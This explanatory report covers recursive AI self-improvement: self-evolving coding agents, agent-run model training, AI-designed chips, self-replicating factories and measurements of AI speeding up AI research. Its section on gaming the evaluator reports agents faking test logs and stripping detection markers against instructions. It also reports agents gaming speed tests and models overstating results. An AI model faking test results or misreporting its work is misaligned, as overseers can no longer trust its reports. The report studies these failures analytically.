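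Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, using the same language model and starting agent. The DGM and HGM used results from 60 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, to guide their searches. None of the three systems used the other two benchmarks for this purpose. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs of each system.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
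|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

ELITE also finished in 4.9 hours on average, compared with 43 for the DGM. The DGM and HGM improved on the tasks that guided them but hardly at all on the others, so much of their improvement seems to have been specific to those tasks. That can't fully explain the differences between benchmarks, because ELITE received no scores from SWE-bench Pro and still gained far more there than elsewhere. The starting agent may have had faults that mattered more on that benchmark.

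This also makes the DGM's original results harder to interpret. In those results, an agent evolved on SWE-bench did about twice as well as the starting agent on Polyglot. That starting agent was much weaker and had to replace whole files to change a line, and many repairs would therefore have helped it on any benchmark. A better starting agent has fewer such flaws to repair.

ELITE still depended on simpler tests, which checked that each program worked. Without them, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. In a run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first accepted change raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. The later gains may have been smaller because scores near the top have less room to rise, but a self-compiling compiler would also produce one large gain followed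 by small ones. Ren and colleagues measured how well the agents coded, but not whether later agents proposed better changes.

### Systems that retrain a model

All these systems leave the weights of their language models unchanged, which limits what they can achieve. Retraining can raise that limit, but each experiment takes much longer.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that post-trained a model with 30 billion weights. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked in parallel. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much results varied by chance, and seven tried different changes to the data or the training code. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the plan for the next round, within rules it couldn't change. People set up the initial system, which then ran without them for several weeks. The model scored 0.86 in a public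 contest in logical reasoning, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of roughly 4,000.

The plan improved in one important way. The agents had their own test, and for two rounds a better score on it meant a better score in the contest. After that, it no longer did.

| Round | Internal test | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
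| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents greatly improved the model's results on equation puzzles, its most obvious weakness, but the contest score barely moved. The planning agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading. For round 4, it asked for changes that would help in the contest even if they lowered the internal score.

A system that detects that its measure has failed and changes its plan has arguably become better at improving. But this happened only once, and nobody ran a fourth round with the old plan for comparison. The contest score also guided the search, so it wasn't a fully independent check.

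The loop was also less recursive than the result might suggest. Every round started from the same recipe, because unnoticed variations had accumulated in an earlier design where agents built on each other's unfinished work. Only the plan and the record of findings carried over between rounds, and the newly trained model didn't take over the research.

Other systems try more directly to improve the part that runs the training. *EvoTrainer* (2026) revises both the training recipe and the diagnostic tools it uses to interpret training results. It beat a human-designed recipe by 4.39 percentage points on a software-engineering test, but that test measures the trained model rather than the new tools. *RSI-Prime* (2026) uses complete records of agents training other models to teach an agent to run later training experiments better. Because this agent is learning to improve models, success on new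 training experiments would directly show that it had become better at doing so.

### When the system games its evaluator

A self-improving system keeps whatever raises its score, including changes that exploit flaws in the scoring. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes several cases. Some agents wrote fake logs of their code passing tests they had never run. The logs then became part of the text the agents worked from, and the agents went on as if their changes had passed.

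The experimenters asked the DGM to fix the problem of faked tool use, and scored its attempts with a function that used special markers to detect the faking. In many cases the DGM found real solutions. In others it removed the markers, although it had been told not to, and one agent that did this got a perfect score. The experimenters caught this because the archive recorded every change.

Gaming the evaluator does more damage in a loop than in a single test, because an agent that cheats its way to a high score is more likely to become a parent. Its descendants then inherit the trick, and the search uses compute on them. An agent that gets better at editing code can also get better at finding flaws in the evaluator. Rising scores could therefore come from a system that is getting better at its task, at cheating, or at both.

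Even without cheating, scores can rise through luck. Suppose 80 agents are equally good and each has a 30% chance of solving any given task. If an experimenter tests each agent on 50 tasks, the best will probably solve about 45%, which looks like a large improvement over the average. The DGM's best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used to guide the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark. Its gain over the starting agent was 24 points on those 50 tasks but 16.5 points on the full benchmark, about a third less.

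Hidden tests reduce both problems, and AIDE² provides some evidence that they work. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips. They timed each program in isolation, then put it into real training code to see how much of the speed-up remained. By this measure, the original agent gamed the test in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32%, and the human-designed agent in 39%. The search had not rewarded agents for gaming less, and nobody knows which of the seven changes was responsible for the drop.

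Even a hidden test can need repairs. On one of AIDE²'s tasks, a single failed case crashed the whole scoring script. The final agent patched the fault, which was helpful, but the patch would also raise the agent's measured score on that task without improving its solutions.

Improvement on a fixed test also slows or stops once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). The paper presents a method that lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This can keep the search going, but 80% on this month's test may then mean something different from 80% on last month's. To find out whether the system has become better at making improvements, someone still has to give its old and new versions the same job and judge the results with a test that neither can change.

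## Can machines design and build their own hardware?

The self-improving agents described so far rewrote software, and every version ran on chips that people designed and factories made. To improve its hardware too, a machine would have to design a better chip and get it built. A finished chip design is a computer file, and AI agents can now produce one in hours. Making the chip takes a factory, very pure materials and machines from many specialised suppliers.

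Design alone involves several steps. Engineers choose an architecture, meaning the chip's main units and how they work together. They describe its circuits in a specialised language, check the description for errors, convert it into logic gates, and decide where every gate and wire will go. They then release the finished layout to a factory, a step called "tape-out". *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a new leading-edge chip at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months. Checking often takes more than half the money, because one tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars and nobody can patch a mistake in finished silicon.

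### How AlphaChip learned to arrange a chip

Google's AlphaChip works on floorplanning, which means deciding where to place a chip's large blocks, called macros, many of them memory. A chip also has far more standard cells, which are tiny and contain the logic gates. Long wires slow a chip down and use more power, but crowding everything together can leave too little room for the wires.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game for one player:

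1. The software starts with an empty grid, typically about 30 rows by 30 columns.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, largest first.
3. A conventional program adds the standard cells, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.
4. The network receives its only reward, −(wire length + λ × congestion), where λ sets how much crowded wiring counts.

AlphaChip estimates a wire's length from the smallest rectangle around the points it connects. If those points are at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 3 + 5 = 8. Commercial software evaluates a layout much more accurately but can take over a day, and AlphaChip's neural network needs hundreds of thousands of practice layouts. At ten hours each, 100,000 accurate evaluations in a row would take more than a century. AlphaChip therefore learns from the quick estimate,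 so its layouts are good only if a shorter estimated length usually means a better chip.

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that the network took under six hours to produce chip layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, while the best existing methods took several weeks and needed experts' help. Training on earlier chips made it faster and better at laying out new ones. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that three generations of TPUs, the company's own AI chips, used the network's layouts. Gemini runs on TPUs, so AI was helping to improve the hardware for later AI.

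### The dispute over AlphaChip

Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) argues that the method produces worse layouts than human designers, commercial software or simulated annealing, and is slower than the last two. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer of them as the search goes on. Markov objects that Google reported results on only five of its own secret chip blocks, left practice time out of the six hours, and used starting positions from commercial software without disclosing it. Much of his evidence comes from experiments by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), who rebuilt missing parts of Google's method.

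Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that these experiments had not tested the published method. The network had not first been trained on other chips, which they compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. The experiments had also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training early and used older kinds of chip. In Google's test, leaving out the starting positions did not make the results worse. In a blind comparison on 20 blocks in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 times, lost four and tied three. Goldie and colleagues added that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. He had also alleged research misconduct, which they denied. *Nature*, which published the work in 2021, investigated and let the paper stand with an addendum.

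Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* to address most of these complaints. They started from the pretrained network Google had released, used ten times as many processes as before, doubled the recommended training and added more modern designs. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring in seven of nine cases, while AlphaChip did better on a measure of timing violations in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. On one large design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and a commercial program fewer than three.

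That is good evidence that AlphaChip isn't generally better than older methods on public designs, but it doesn't show how well AlphaChip works inside Google, which trains it on blocks from earlier TPUs that outsiders can't obtain. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results and received none. Google has, however, used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Markov suggests that companies often use their own tools even when better ones exist, and Goldie and colleagues answer that Google would not weaken a multibillion-dollar chip project to support a research paper.

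### Processors designed by AI agents

Floorplanning starts from a circuit people have already designed, but AI can now design the circuit too. *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* describes an early example from China, a processor that an AI method designed in five hours. The researchers sent the design to be manufactured, and the chip performed about as well as Intel's i486, which came out some 30 years earlier.

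In March 2026, Krishna and colleagues at the startup Verkor gave an agent called Design Conductor a 219-word specification. In twelve hours, it produced the layout of a simple processor, roughly as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. The agent found its errors by comparing the processor's behaviour with a trusted simulator. When one test stored a value in the wrong place, the agent traced the fault to an instruction that the processor should have cancelled after a jump.

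Krishna and colleagues still think experienced architects need to guide such agents. Their agent sometimes read a circuit description like an ordinary program whose lines run in order, and once reasoned that fewer lines would make a faster circuit. It also needed a very exact specification. Without a limit on average clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes designed a significantly slower processor. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor had tested the design only in simulation.

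Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, started with a much stronger processor, BOOM, which researchers had developed for more than a decade. In each round, several agents each studied one part of the processor, such as a cache, and proposed one change. Other agents wrote the changes, fixed bugs and shortened the slowest circuit paths. The system then tested the design on 128 short samples of standard benchmark programs in an environment that the agents couldn't alter.

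In less than a month, with nobody intervening, the agents raised the number of instructions completed per clock cycle by 85% and the clock speed by 27%. Together these make

1.85 × 1.27 ≈ 2.35

which agrees with the measured speed-up of 2.34. The new processor, BLOOM, takes up 33% more area, so its speed per unit of area rose by about 76%.

Before that run, people had spent many months designing and revising the loop that agents used to improve the processor. In an early version, agents always worked on the worst bottlenecks, which hardly changed from round to round, so Cui and colleagues made later agents study every part of the processor in turn. When the number of instructions per cycle stopped rising, the researchers changed the goal to reducing total running time.

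Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* describes Frostbite, an architecture devised by agents at the startup Architect Labs. Frostbite breaks a program into small operations, many of which can run in any order. One chess-like puzzle becomes 3,183 operations, and the longest chain that must run in order has 262 steps, so about 12 operations can run at once. In simulation, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core that the company won't name. The advantage was 6.02 times on the ten programs used to tune the design and 3.83 times, the fairer figure, on the 15 held back for the final test.

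Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes two AI chips, Architect Labs' Redwood and OpenAI's Jalapeño. In the table, an FPGA is a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture to run a new design without having a new chip made.

| Processor | What AI did | What people did | Where it has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkor's processor | Everything from specification to layout | Wrote the specification and ended the run | Simulation |
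| BLOOM | Proposed, wrote and combined improvements | Designed the original processor and the loop | FPGA |
| Frostbite | Devised the architecture and designed the circuits | Chose the programs it had to run well | Simulation |
| Redwood | Designed and checked the circuits | Wrote the specification (two people) | FPGA |
| Jalapeño | Helped to implement, check and optimise the circuits | Designed the architecture | Manufactured chip |

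OpenAI took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out with Jalapeño, the only one of the five that exists as its own chip. It is also the one in which people did the most design work. In a smaller project, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and checked the processor, while a person set the goals, suggested directions, approved work and decided when to stop. Synopsys also insists on keeping engineers involved, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). The article adds that the advertised speed-ups for such tools are figures from the sellers or their customers.

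A design that works in simulation may still fail as a chip. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports an industry survey in which 5% of respondents got a working chip from the first manufacturing round in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. The scientist who leads the survey warned against attributing the fall to any single cause.

### From a layout to a working computer

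A fabrication plant, or fab, builds a chip's circuits on a silicon wafer in hundreds of steps over months. The most advanced fabs, such as those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other factories package the chips and make the memory, circuit boards and cooling equipment that go with them. A data centre also needs a building, transformers and a power supply, and all of these need metals and minerals from mines and refineries.

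Faster design shortens only part of this process. Krishna and colleagues expect agents to cut the design time of the most complex chips from 18–36 months to three to six. If design takes 24 months and manufacturing and testing take another six, cutting design to four months reduces the total from 30 months to ten. New chips would then arrive three times as fast, although design would be six times as fast. Even if design took no time, each generation would still take six months to manufacture and test.

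### Closure

A machine that built its own hardware would have to reproduce this whole chain or buy from it. A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. Von Neumann's constructor avoided most of the problem because it found ready-made parts floating around it.

Suppose a factory weighs 1,000 tonnes and makes 95% of its own parts by mass. Every copy still needs 50 tonnes of imports. If the number of factories doubles each year, one factory becomes 1,024 in ten years, and the 1,023 new ones need about 51,000 tonnes of imports. If suppliers can deliver only 500 tonnes a year, then

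new factories per year ≤ 500 ÷ 50 = 10

however many factories already exist. Growth is then no longer exponential. Raising closure to 99% allows 50 new factories a year, which is a much higher limit but still a limit.

Closure by mass can also make a factory look more independent than it is. A factory that makes every part of a robot except the chips has high closure by mass, because chips weigh very little, but it still depends on TSMC or a similar company. Missing bolts would be less of a problem because many suppliers could provide them.

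In 1980, a NASA summer study designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. Rockets would land a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Its robots would mine lunar soil, extract materials from it, make parts and assemble a second factory in about a year. The study cited estimates that manufacturing in space could reach 90 to 96% closure, the share of mass that doesn't have to come from Earth. The rest would be "vitamin parts", such as microchips and ball bearings, so at that level each 100-tonne copy would need four to ten tonnes from Earth. However, the estimates came from work on factories that didn't have to copy themselves, and nobody has built the lunar factory.

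The NASA team also gave an extreme example of von Neumann's warning about choosing parts that are too large. Replication would be very easy for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, completed its first 3D printer in 2008. The printer could make about half of its own parts, not counting fasteners. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembled the copy by hand. The share of parts also overstates how much of itself the printer could make, because a plastic bracket counts as much as a circuit board.

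### Robots that help make robots

Robots still do only part of the work of making robots, even at UBTECH's Liuzhou plant, and the robots' chips come from elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Five more years at that rate would bring output to

16,000 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 16 million

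robots a year, but Epoch AI warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Production of four-legged robots, at 81,000, was doubling every ten months. For robotic arms, which already do much of the work in car factories, output was 570,000 and doubling only every eight years. Epoch AI's analysis assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories, so its doubling times describe a growing industry and not machines copying themselves.

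### How fast could an automated industry double?

*The industrial explosion*, published in 2025 by the research group Forethought, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Forethought estimates that workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations would triple output, and that twice as many people would do manual work. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to ten. In the second stage, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. The third relies on nanotechnology, using machines that build things on a very small scale. Forethought thinks the supply of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

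Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. According to Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, the estimate treats labour as free and uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The estimated doubling time is about a year even with heavy regulation.

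A simpler calculation shows how such an estimate works. Suppose $100 worth of machines and buildings can produce another $100 worth in a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the economy reinvests everything, its stock of equipment doubles in a year. If people consume half the output, the stock grows by 50% a year and takes about 1.7 years to double. The calculation also assumes that labour is free, which is hard to justify because it requires robots that can do every job in the chain, including those in a chip factory.

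In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why the case for recursive self-improvement may be stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that a second identical factory can make as much as the first, while a second identical researcher may only repeat the first one's discoveries. But the second factory needs its own land, minerals and energy, which could become scarce.

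A commenter on *The industrial explosion* objected that solar power sets a minimum doubling time. A factory can't finish a copy until its panels have collected enough energy to make that copy, including the copy's own panels. If a copy takes two gigawatt-hours to make and the panels supply one gigawatt-hour a year, doubling takes at least two years. Adding panels helps less and less, because each copy then needs more panels too. Doubling can't take less time than a panel needs to collect the energy used to make it, which is around a year for present panels. A solar-powered industry that doubled in weeks would need panels that take far less energy to make.

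### Does self-improvement have to wait for hardware?

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* quotes Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, who dismisses the idea of AI systems building better and better AI by themselves as nonsense. He argues that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

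Chipmaking is hard to learn from documents alone because fabs depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced engineer may recognise that a machine is about to drift out of adjustment without being able to give a complete rule for it. In 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first advanced plant in Arizona because it lacked enough skilled workers, and it planned to send technicians from Taiwan to help. TSMC already had all its own manuals but still needed people with experience.

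Other knowledge is written down but secret. Cui and colleagues gave their agents timing data for an old 130-nanometre manufacturing process because confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from sharing the details of advanced ones. A chipmaker could give its own agents those details. Tacit knowledge would take longer to acquire. AI systems could learn it from sensors and from experiments on the machines, but a batch of wafers takes months to complete, whereas Karpathy's agent got a result every five minutes.

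The usual reply is that software can improve first. Forethought expects AI to automate cognitive work before physical work, partly because a field such as AI research involves a narrower range of tasks. A laboratory doesn't need a new fab to improve its training methods, and AlphaEvolve found tile sizes that made better use of chips Google already had.

Bentley's condition is therefore too strict for recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, since one software gain can help produce the next on the same chips. How far that could go with fixed compute depends on how much of the research needs large experiments. His objection is much stronger against the idea that an AI system could do entirely without people, because its chips would eventually fail and it would need a fab and the fab's whole supply chain to replace them.

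## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The best outside estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

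Other figures are much larger. Anthropic's engineers produce over 45 times as much code as they did in 2024, and some of its staff say AI makes them 12 times as productive. But AI agents failed when researchers gave them a complete research question and six days to answer it.

These results measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. Counts of code and agents show how much work AI does, but not how much that work is worth. Tests on set tasks show how well AI does a job that is already defined. Whole research projects also test whether it can decide what to do and recognise a good answer. Estimating the pace of progress requires tracking how quickly the models improve. METR (2026) notes in a July post on measuring research agents that this evidence always arrives late, since nobody can test a model before it exists. It adds that the contributions of people and computing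 power have to be separated from AI's.

### Code, agents and hours

From 2021 to 2024, the amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added to the company's software per day stayed about the same. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much as in 2024, according to Anthropic, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May. In an October securities filing, the company put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level.

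Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Even if all the code were good, the gain would probably be less than eightfold. Suppose an engineer has eight ideas for programs but time to write only one this week, so she picks the most useful. If AI lets her write all eight, she produces eight times as much code, but the other seven programs are ones she considered less useful, so the value of her work rises less than eightfold.

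In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have been done otherwise, so the four years don't count as time saved.

The jump from eight to 45 is another reason not to measure progress by the amount of code. If progress had risen in proportion to code, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times faster from one quarter to the next. METR found no speedup close to that.

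Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude leads. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 0, AI isn't involved. At level 3, it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works without human involvement. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic's own models rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages, so the result depends partly on the accuracy of their ratings.

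Leading 26% of the work doesn't make research 26% faster. Suppose those tasks once took 26% of the staff's time and now take none. The rest would still take 74% as long as the whole did before, so research would go

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast

The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts hours instead, and reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this is 24.8 hours of agents running for each eight-hour day. The total includes agents that other agents started. It doesn't mean that the agents did three times as much research as the people, because an agent that works for eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full workday.

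The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had grown a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks on their own. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

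The best evidence in OpenAI's account that agents do useful work may be that researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Researchers could be wrong about how much faster AI makes them, but they presumably wouldn't ask colleagues for help less often unless they were getting it elsewhere.

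### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the company's best internal model put the figure at around 12 times, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before.

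METR gives these later answers very little weight because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and the way it framed its questions. It also cited its own earlier research, which found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

That research included a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

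The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so the slowdown is almost no evidence about the agents of late 2026. The error in the programmers' estimates is more relevant. They had just worked both with and without AI, and they still thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, had to imagine doing their present jobs without AI.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Programmers from the original trial now seemed to finish tasks about 18% sooner with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. The trial had also become hard to run because many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR therefore thought the result probably understated the benefit. Randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure how much AI helps, but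 they become less practical as people come to depend on the tools.

### Amdahl's law

Even a perfectly accurate measure of how much faster individuals work wouldn't give the speed of a whole laboratory. Suppose a project takes ten weeks. Nine go on writing code and running experiments, and one goes on deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the nine weeks' work ten times faster, it takes 0.9 weeks. The deciding still takes a week, so the project takes 1.9 weeks and the overall speed-up is

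10 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 5.3

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The table shows how the part that doesn't speed up limits the total.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That work goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | That work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
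| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the ten-week project, AI raises the share of time spent deciding from a tenth to more than half. Making the coding ten times faster again would save less than a week. Code review became this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing code faster than people could read it, so Claude now reviews proposed changes too. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website.

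Amdahl's law also shows how 12 times the productivity could be consistent with twice the progress. If AI made 55% of Anthropic's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. There is no evidence that 55% is the right share, and the staff's estimates may be too high.

The law assumes that people go on doing the same project in the same way. But a researcher who can run an experiment in an hour instead of a day may run ten and choose among them afterwards, which could make deciding easier or harder. Researchers also sometimes have to wait for computers, no matter how quickly the code gets written.

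### Tests with a fixed goal

AI already does very well when someone else sets the goal and decides how to score the results. On Anthropic's training-code test, for example, Claude's speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic gives every new model the same test, so the models can be compared fairly, but the code that companies use to train their largest models has less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's real training code cut total training time by 1%.

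AI has also become good at repeating published research. On CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score 15 months later.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a harder test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. An unreleased model called Model 2 found the cause in 62.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

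Choosing what to do next is harder than diagnosing a known fault, and Anthropic has tried to test that too. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

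All the moments came from places where the person had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. What this means for ordinary research depends on how often people choose badly. If they do so in a share w of cases, a model with these results has the better idea in

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of them. That exceeds one half only if w is more than about 68%. Mythos Preview would therefore have been useful as a second opinion when a researcher was stuck, but a poor replacement for a researcher who was right more than a third of the time.

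### Whole research projects

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how can a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one? The floor is the score the weak model gets on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that a new method closes:

(score with the new method − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

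If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, for example, a score of 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using a total of 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed their own ideas, tested them and shared their findings.

The agents worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a normal week, so the comparison wasn't equal. But a laboratory can start more agents far more easily than it can hire more researchers, and the gap between 97% and 23% is large. A more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A method can score well in a small experiment by exploiting a quirk of that experiment. People also chose the problem and designed the scoring, which gave the agents a clear direction.

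Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed that advantage. They used two papers that had been written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, and the researchers who had written the original graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

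Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for running experiments. With almost no technical help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who were asked beforehand and answered, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

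The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, much like those the human researchers had tried first, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments, and each spent less than half its money. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its grader called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

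Each agent could send its draft to another AI agent for review. The reviewer found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by qualifying their claims instead of changing the research. They were honest about their results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or faked anything.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Better models could still change the result quickly.

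AI systems have written papers that passed ordinary peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit several papers and announce only the successes. If reviewers wrongly accept a poor paper one time in five, three poor papers have a

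1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

chance of producing at least one acceptance.

A third test suggests that a clear score isn't always enough for models to match human researchers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described the test, in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The models' reports also made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

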